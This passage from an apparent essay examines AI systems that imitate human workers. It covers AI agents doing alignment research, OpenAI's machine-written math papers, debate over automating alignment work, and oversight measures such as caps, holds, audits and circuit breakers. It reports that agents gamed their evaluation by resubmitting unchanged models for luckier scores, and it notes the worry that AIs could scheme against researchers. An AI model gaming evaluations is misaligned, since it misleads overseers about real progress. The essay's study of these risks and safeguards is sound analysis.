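For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on an idea for one of these faults, covering seven faults in total. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't see a score and try again. But the agents cost about $4 an hour each, against $150 for a person, so they might still be better value in a much fairer comparison.

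The agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues point out that this biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and luck varied their scores with a standard deviation of about two points, the best score would be about five points too high. With only three methods, it would be less than two points too high. Trying many methods can therefore mislead even an honest researcher. Some of the agents also exploited luck deliberately. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. The program that checked for cheating was built on the same model as the agents, so it may miss some of the same problems they do.

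The agents also chose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own answers with the flattery removed, and on power-seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. This similarity did no obvious harm. Results didn't improve when Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea to start from. In a final behavioral audit, methods chosen for novelty did much better on one fault and worse on another. Diversity may matter less when a test can show within an hour that an idea has failed.

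Chen and colleagues also went beyond text and small experiments by having a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, design training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, close to the released version's 72%. One AI's research had shaped another AI that might itself do research. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten faults they measured.

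Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no score to improve. They gave agents built on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data have changed. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

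The agents did all the engineering without help and started with hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they dropped their ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with a different company's model failed in much the same way. Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew they were reading machine-written work, though Kirgis and colleagues think the quality was too low for this to matter.

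These results may strengthen the case for imitation. The agents were fast and technically capable, but they lacked the authors' sense of when a question was settled and which ideas deserved another week. An accurate imitator of the authors would have that sense.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, most of them written by a model it hadn't released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and an average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If each manuscript took a week to check, one expert would need about 16 working years to check them all.

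OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the cause was a single sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. This is a small example of the chain problem. OpenAI says its own audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, so within about a day it had withdrawn or corrected 2.4% of the total.

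That is a low rate so far, but probably few people have read most of the papers closely. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to prove correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, Infobae reports. One mathematician called some of the texts AI garbage, while another noticed that those he looked at cited other people's work better. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a third found the paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Michael Douglas of Harvard, however, saw the start of a new era.

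Review in mathematics can keep up with a machine when proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. A month earlier, the same model had produced a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. It took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Checking the solution took less time than finding it, whereas the benefits office needed 200 readers to keep up with its imitator.

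A verified proof can still be of little use to people. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct, but James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from its 166 pages. That is disappointing for a theorem, but it would be much worse for the design of a superintelligence, because no program can confirm that "this system is safe" means what its readers hope, so people would have to understand the argument themselves.

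### Whether the speed is worth the risk

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes these dangers seriously in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, but he still favors going ahead and thinks "we have a real shot" at doing it safely. His goal is an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best humans, which he calls an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". He worries that people won't be able to evaluate its work, that the AI may be scheming against them, and that developers may not give the project enough time and resources. An accurate imitator of an honest researcher would remove the worry about scheming but not the other two.

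Carlsmith proposes to start with empirical research, where experiments show fairly soon whether an idea works, and to use the results to make progress on conceptual questions. The two studies of AI agents support this order, since the agents did well when they had a score to improve but badly when they had to judge for themselves what would settle a question. Empirical work also includes much of alignment research, since many of the tasks are ordinary engineering, as *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* points out. But the hardest step comes last, when someone still has to judge whether good scores on weak systems mean that a much stronger one is safe.

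A reply to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raises a deeper objection. Companies can measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure, but progress in alignment depends on human judgment, which may be wrong, and an alignment failure may be permanent. If so, automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment, however hard people work on alignment.

Carlsmith's best argument for speed is that human researchers may be too slow. If AI systems soon improve rapidly, researchers won't have twenty years to argue, replicate results and change their minds. The copies then only have to beat the rushed work people could finish in time, which is a much lower standard than a healthy field sets. Suppose dangerous AI is two years away whatever anyone does. If people alone have a 10% chance of finding a sound safety plan by then, and the copies' unchecked chain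 of ten results has a 60% chance of being sound, refusing to use the copies would be reckless.

The calculation changes if developers might delay launching. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between failing to find a solution and wrongly believing that one has been found. Developers who know they have no plan may wait, but a convincing wrong plan removes their reason to wait. Let *w* be the chance that every developer would wait without a plan. Suppose that a sound plan always works, and that launching without one always ends in disaster. People working without the copies then avoid disaster with probability 0.1 + 0.9*w*, and people who trust the copies' unchecked chain avoid it with probability 0.6. Using the copies is better only if *w* is below about 56%.

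If the copies and outside researchers both check every result, the chain is 95% likely to be sound, and using it is better unless *w* is above about 94%. The case for the copies is therefore much stronger when other people check their work, even if it takes a year to check what the copies wrote in nine days. With two years left, there is time for that, but a developer who believes a rival is three weeks behind may decide there isn't enough time.

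## Limits that restore the original conditions, and what they cost

If the benefits office spends a year checking what the copies wrote in nine days, it loses most of the advantage of their speed. It can limit the damage in ways that sacrifice less speed. Each is meant to restore part of the conditions the officer worked under, so that the imitator's letters have the same effects as hers, as the fairness condition requires.

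### A cap on the rate

The simplest limit is to let the imitator decide no more claims than the office can afford to get wrong before it notices. The number of harmful decisions is throughput times detection lag times the share that are wrong and take effect. With second readers, that share is 0.5%. To stay within the officer's 2 wrong decisions, the office needs

claims per day ≤ 2 / (0.005 × lag in days) = 400 / lag in days

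If the office takes ten days to discover a fault, the cap is 40 claims a day, so the imitator can work no faster than the officer. If it took one day, the cap would rise to 400. If it took one hour of an eight-hour day, the cap would be 3,200, and the office would need 16 second readers, each reading 200 drafts a day. Without those readers, 1% of the decisions would be wrong and the cap would fall to 1,600. Each reader therefore allows another 100 claims a day, more than two officers can decide.

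The hard part is reducing the lag to an hour. The post takes days, so the office would have to phone claimants the same morning, and the claimants would have to recognize the mistake when they heard it.

A cap of 3,200 also leaves 36,800 of the day's claims undecided. The office would need 920 officers to handle them. If it lets them wait instead, the backlog reaches 368,000 after ten days, and a new claimant waits 115 working days for an answer. Naito proves that, in general, a cap on review time protects reviewers whatever work comes in, but the backlog grows without limit if the work admitted exceeds the cap on average. Naito defends caps because everyone can see a queue and argue about it, whereas nobody sees reviewers becoming less careful. That is a good reason for a patent office to prefer a cap, but a family that can't pay the rent might prefer an answer today, even with a 1% chance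 that it's wrong.

For systems that accept unlimited submissions, Naito proposes an allowance that people could exceed only if a verified person spends some time waiting for each extra submission. Writing a patent application used to take someone's time, and the wait restores that limit, because running a thousand copies of an AI system doesn't give their owner more hours. In Naito's simulation, which rests on assumed numbers, the scheme postpones overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening review. Most runs lose that advantage if the scheme's effect wears off within about six years.

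### Holding back what nobody can undo

An office can decide quickly and still act slowly. Suppose it sends a letter at once but waits some days before it stops a payment. For a hold shorter than the detection lag,

lasting losses = throughput × (lag − hold) × share wrong × share that nobody can undo

If the imitator runs at full speed with a ten-day lag, and 5% of wrong decisions make a family lose its home, 100 families lose their homes without a hold, 50 with a five-day hold and none with a ten-day hold. The hold only works if the letter goes out before the money stops. If families learn of the decision when the money stops, the hold also delays their complaints, so it doesn't help.

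Holds cost money. Suppose a quarter of the 40,000 daily decisions end a payment of $20 a day. A ten-day hold then costs $2 million for each day's decisions. Over ten days, that comes to $20 million to save 100 homes, or $200,000 per home. Most of that money goes to people who no longer qualify, and the office could probably help more families by spending it another way. But if it holds only the tenth of these decisions that affect people already behind with their rent, and all 100 families are among them, the cost falls to $20,000 per home. It is therefore best to hold only the few decisions likely to do lasting harm, as long as the office can tell which they are.

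### Starting small and checking at random

The office could also start the imitator at 40 claims a day and multiply that number by ten every ten working days, reaching 40,000 a day after 30 working days. If a fault shows up in the first stage, it has done no more damage than the officer would have done. By the end of the third stage, the imitator has decided 44,400 claims. By then, a problem that affects one claim in 10,000 has had a 99% chance of coming up, and one that affects one in 100,000 has had a 36% chance.

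The office must wait between stages for the last replies to arrive, which adds about a week each time. A small trial also can't show how applicants will behave once the imitator decides every claim and cheating it becomes worthwhile.

Random audits measure the error rate of a system already in use. By the same 3/n rule as for tests, auditors have to check about 300,000 cases without finding a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If they find one, they have to check about 474,000 in total. One person checking 200 cases a day would need 1,500 working days, or nearly seven years, to check 300,000.

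The figures also assume that the auditor recognizes every error. An auditor who misses half of them needs 600,000 clean cases. Naito suggests planting known errors among the files to find out how many reviewers miss. If an auditor finds 50 out of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 40% and 60%.

Audits are much better at discovering a common fault than at proving that rare ones are absent. Suppose ten auditors each check 20 random decisions a day and phone the claimant or employer each time, so they recognize every mistake. At an error rate of 0.5%, they find one wrong decision a day and see a pattern after about two days. By then the imitator has sent out 400 wrong decisions, instead of the 2,000 it would have sent out in ten days.

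### Stopping automatically

Two days is still far too slow for a machine like Knight's order router. Stock markets have the longest experience with limits that act within seconds. The SEC's guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains that, under current American rules, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. Individual stocks have their own limits. If a stock's price reaches the edge of a band around its average over the last five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

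The exchanges took decades to settle on these numbers, according to a New York Stock Exchange filing in the Federal Register (2021). They set the first triggers, in 1988, as fixed numbers of points, which then equaled falls of about 12% and 19%. As the market rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage, and the first halt came in 1997 after a fall of only 4.54%. Regulators concluded that this was too small a fall to justify a halt, and the exchanges raised the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%. On the day of the 2010 flash crash, the Dow Jones index fell about 9%, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. The exchanges then lowered the triggers to the present levels.

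The new rules had their first real use in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, once within about a second of the opening. All 9,000-plus shares stopped trading as planned. CME, the Chicago exchange where E-Minis trade, had to halt trading manually after hearing the news on a conference call. It was about a minute late, long enough for about 4,400 contracts to change hands, or for the imitator to send 83 letters.

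Whether halts calm a market is less clear. A study by the exchanges concluded that the 2020 halts calmed the market without causing harm. But prices fell further after the halt on all four days, and nobody can know what they would have done without it. CME Group (2010) similarly credits its own five-second pause for the rally on the day of the flash crash, but an exchange is not a neutral judge of its own safeguard.

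The main worry about halts is the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before trading stops and so bring the halt about. The exchanges' study found no sign of it at 7% or 13%. However, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that prices swing more as a halt comes closer, and its market data support this. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that two halts in January 2016 failed to stabilize Chinese share prices. The case for halts seems stronger when the cause is a faulty machine, because its orders aren't driven by panic. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated price falls caused by erroneous orders and found that halts and price limits protected the market about equally well if both used the same settings.

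A benefits office has no price index to watch, but it could halt when the imitator refuses many more claims than the officer used to. This would catch a sudden change in the claims, but not a rule the officer had always misread, because the resulting refusals are part of her normal rate and an accurate imitator has the same rate. Complaints would reveal the misreading, but only after they arrived by post. A known limit can also cause a rush here. If people hear that emergency grants stop after the first 500 each day, they will apply early.

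### Two officers who disagree

Imitating several people is usually a way to keep one mistake from affecting everyone at once, but it can also help find mistakes before any letter goes out. Suppose the office imitates two officers, has both imitators decide every claim, and gives a person only the files on which they disagree. Each imitator is wrong on 1% of claims. If they share half of their errors because the officers attended the same training, both are wrong on 0.5% of claims and exactly one is wrong on another 1%. They therefore disagree on 400 files a day, which two readers can handle. If the readers always pick the right draft, 0.5% of the decisions are still wrong, the same as when 200 readers check a single imitator's drafts.

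Ten auditors can then look for the misreadings that the two officers share:

| Arrangement | Claims per day | People checking | Wrong decisions before the fault is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer and her second reader | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Imitator, one-hour lag | 3,200 | 16 | 2 |
| Imitator, ten-day lag | 40,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Two imitators and random audits | 40,000 | 12 | 400 |

A thousand officers with 200 readers would also send out about 2,000 wrong decisions in ten days, so the last arrangement does better than the workforce it replaces. The result depends heavily on how much the two officers have in common. If they share all their misreadings, comparing their decisions catches none of them. Where the rules leave room for judgment, the officers may also disagree on many claims that neither gets wrong. If they disagreed on 10% of the files, the office would need 20 readers instead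 of two. The office would also have to test both imitators and accept treating some similar claimants differently.

### Asking the person

Another option is for the imitator to hand a claim to the real officer when it isn't sure what she would do. In the example from Cohen and colleagues, the learner asked the travel agent about roughly 487 of some 12,300 restaurant requests, or about 4%. Those questions came up in only 1.5% of all steps, because clients ask for a restaurant in three steps out of eight and the learner never needs help with the others. If each request took as long as a benefits claim, a person would need 12 working days to answer the learner's questions, while the imitator could handle all the requests in two and a half hours.

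As with the hostel letters, asking the person guards against copying errors and not against her own mistakes.

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to predict a human reviewer's answer, which it treats as correct. The method starts with any AI model's answer and stated confidence, and corrects both using similar cases where people overruled the model. It then calculates a confidence threshold from the answers people have already given, and sends every case below it to a person, along with some extra cases to learn from. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong final decision stays below a chosen limit at every step, even while the system keeps learning.

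They tested the method on four datasets on driving, hate speech, robots' use of tools and workplace hazards. It needed 25–81% fewer human answers than the alternatives. With a 5% limit on errors, it referred 21.7% of the workplace cases to a human, compared with 57.1% for a method that doesn't learn from the answers. These savings are large, but the tests used a benchmark's stored answers in place of a human.

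The proof assumes that cases come independently from one unchanging source and that the human is always right. The first assumption fails when applicants learn what the system accepts, and the second fails because the officer sometimes makes mistakes. The limit is also an average over all cases, so the errors could fall mostly on one group of people. In the driving data, at least, the average error rate stayed below 5% in all six regions that Zhang and colleagues examined. For the benefits office, 5% would be ten times its present error rate, and referring 21.7% of the claims would create enough work for 217 officers.

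### The part that stays slow

When people have to do part of each job, their share limits how fast the whole can go. Let *h* be the share of the original working time that stays human, and suppose a machine does the rest *s* times faster. If the steps have to follow one another,

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate the gain from speeding up part of a program. If humans still do a tenth of the work, a machine that is 100 times faster makes the whole job 9.2 times faster, and one that is 1,000 times faster makes it 9.9 times faster. No machine can make it more than ten times faster. If the travel agent has to answer 4% of the requests one after another, the limit is about 25 times faster.

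Keeping a tenth of the human time limits speed much more in research than in benefits claims. An officer who spends 72 seconds on each claim instead of 12 minutes can handle 400 a day, so the office can process all 40,000 with a hundred officers, a tenth of the number it needed before. But adding people doesn't speed up a chain of ten research results if each builds on the one before and needs its own human check. If the chain took a researcher two and a half years and a tenth of that time stays human, it will still take at least three months.

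### Safety that no employee can offer

The limits so far only make up for what the imitator lacks, but the imitator also allows checks that are impractical or impossible with a person. Before sending any letters, the office can run it on 5,000 old files in an hour. The officer would need 125 working days to get through that many. If 1% of the files belong to a type she misreads, about 50 of the imitator's decisions will be wrong. The office can find the pattern and correct it before anyone is harmed, whereas the officer's own misreading came to light only after two people had received wrong decisions.

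But testing the imitator on old files requires knowing the right answers. If the files contain only the officer's decisions, the imitator will get an excellent score for matching them, even where the officer misread the case. The office needs files that someone else has decided independently or that a tribunal has reviewed, though tribunals see only the cases that people appeal.

After a failure, investigators can restore exactly what the imitator had seen and run it again with one fact changed. If it refused a woman's claim, they can change her address and see whether it still refuses. Nobody can do this with a human officer, who remembers the case and may honestly misremember the reasons for the decision. An office can also store every input and decision, but these records help only if someone reads them, as Knight's 97 unread e-mails show.

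Freedom from tiredness is a less obvious advantage. Suppose the officer gets 0.8% of claims wrong in the morning and 1.2% in the afternoon. A perfectly accurate imitator that has her whole day in its history also makes more errors in the afternoon. An operator can avoid this by giving each copy a history in which it is always nine in the morning, which lowers the overall error rate from 1% to 0.8%. Few people would object, although the office would then be using an improved version of her rather than an exact imitation.

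An imitator could well be safer than the person it imitates, even at high volume, if the office using it has independent answers to test it against, good records and enough auditors. Buying the imitator does not automatically provide these.

### The pressure to remove limits

Whether offices keep such limits depends on what they save by dropping them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act on their own. He gives two reasons: waiting for a human takes time and money, and a system that chooses its own actions can also choose what to learn from, which makes it more capable. The second reason matters less for an imitator, which isn't supposed to become more capable than the person it imitates, but developers may be tempted to give up imitation altogether to gain that capability.

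The first reason applies to the benefits office, but more to some limits than to others. With a cap of 3,200 claims a day, the office must employ 920 officers to handle the rest, so at every budget meeting someone will propose raising the cap. Ten auditors cost little by comparison, so limits that need few people are more likely to survive.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, because regulation, liability and the need to learn from experience hold them back, and because a poorly controlled system is bad for business. Utah's prescription program fits this view, since doctors were still approving every renewal nine months after it began. Cigna's bulk denials and Robodebt fit it less well, because patients and claimants bore most of the harm from wrong decisions.

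Whether auditors are worth the expense to an office depends largely on who pays for the mistakes. Suppose each wrong decision costs a family $1,000, and ten auditors cost $600,000 a year. If they discover a fault after 400 wrong decisions instead of 2,000, they prevent $1.6 million of harm. If the office has to compensate every family, the auditors pay for themselves as long as such a fault occurs at least once every two years and eight months. If only 5% of the families claim compensation, the office saves $80,000 per fault, and the auditors would have to catch seven or eight such faults a year to cover their cost.

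Competition adds to the pressure to drop a limit when a rival can gain by dropping it first. American stock exchanges avoided this problem in 2012 by all adopting the same rule for market-wide trading halts, so none could attract business by staying open while the others stopped. A health insurer that pays its doctors to read every file has no such protection unless a regulator makes its competitors do the same.
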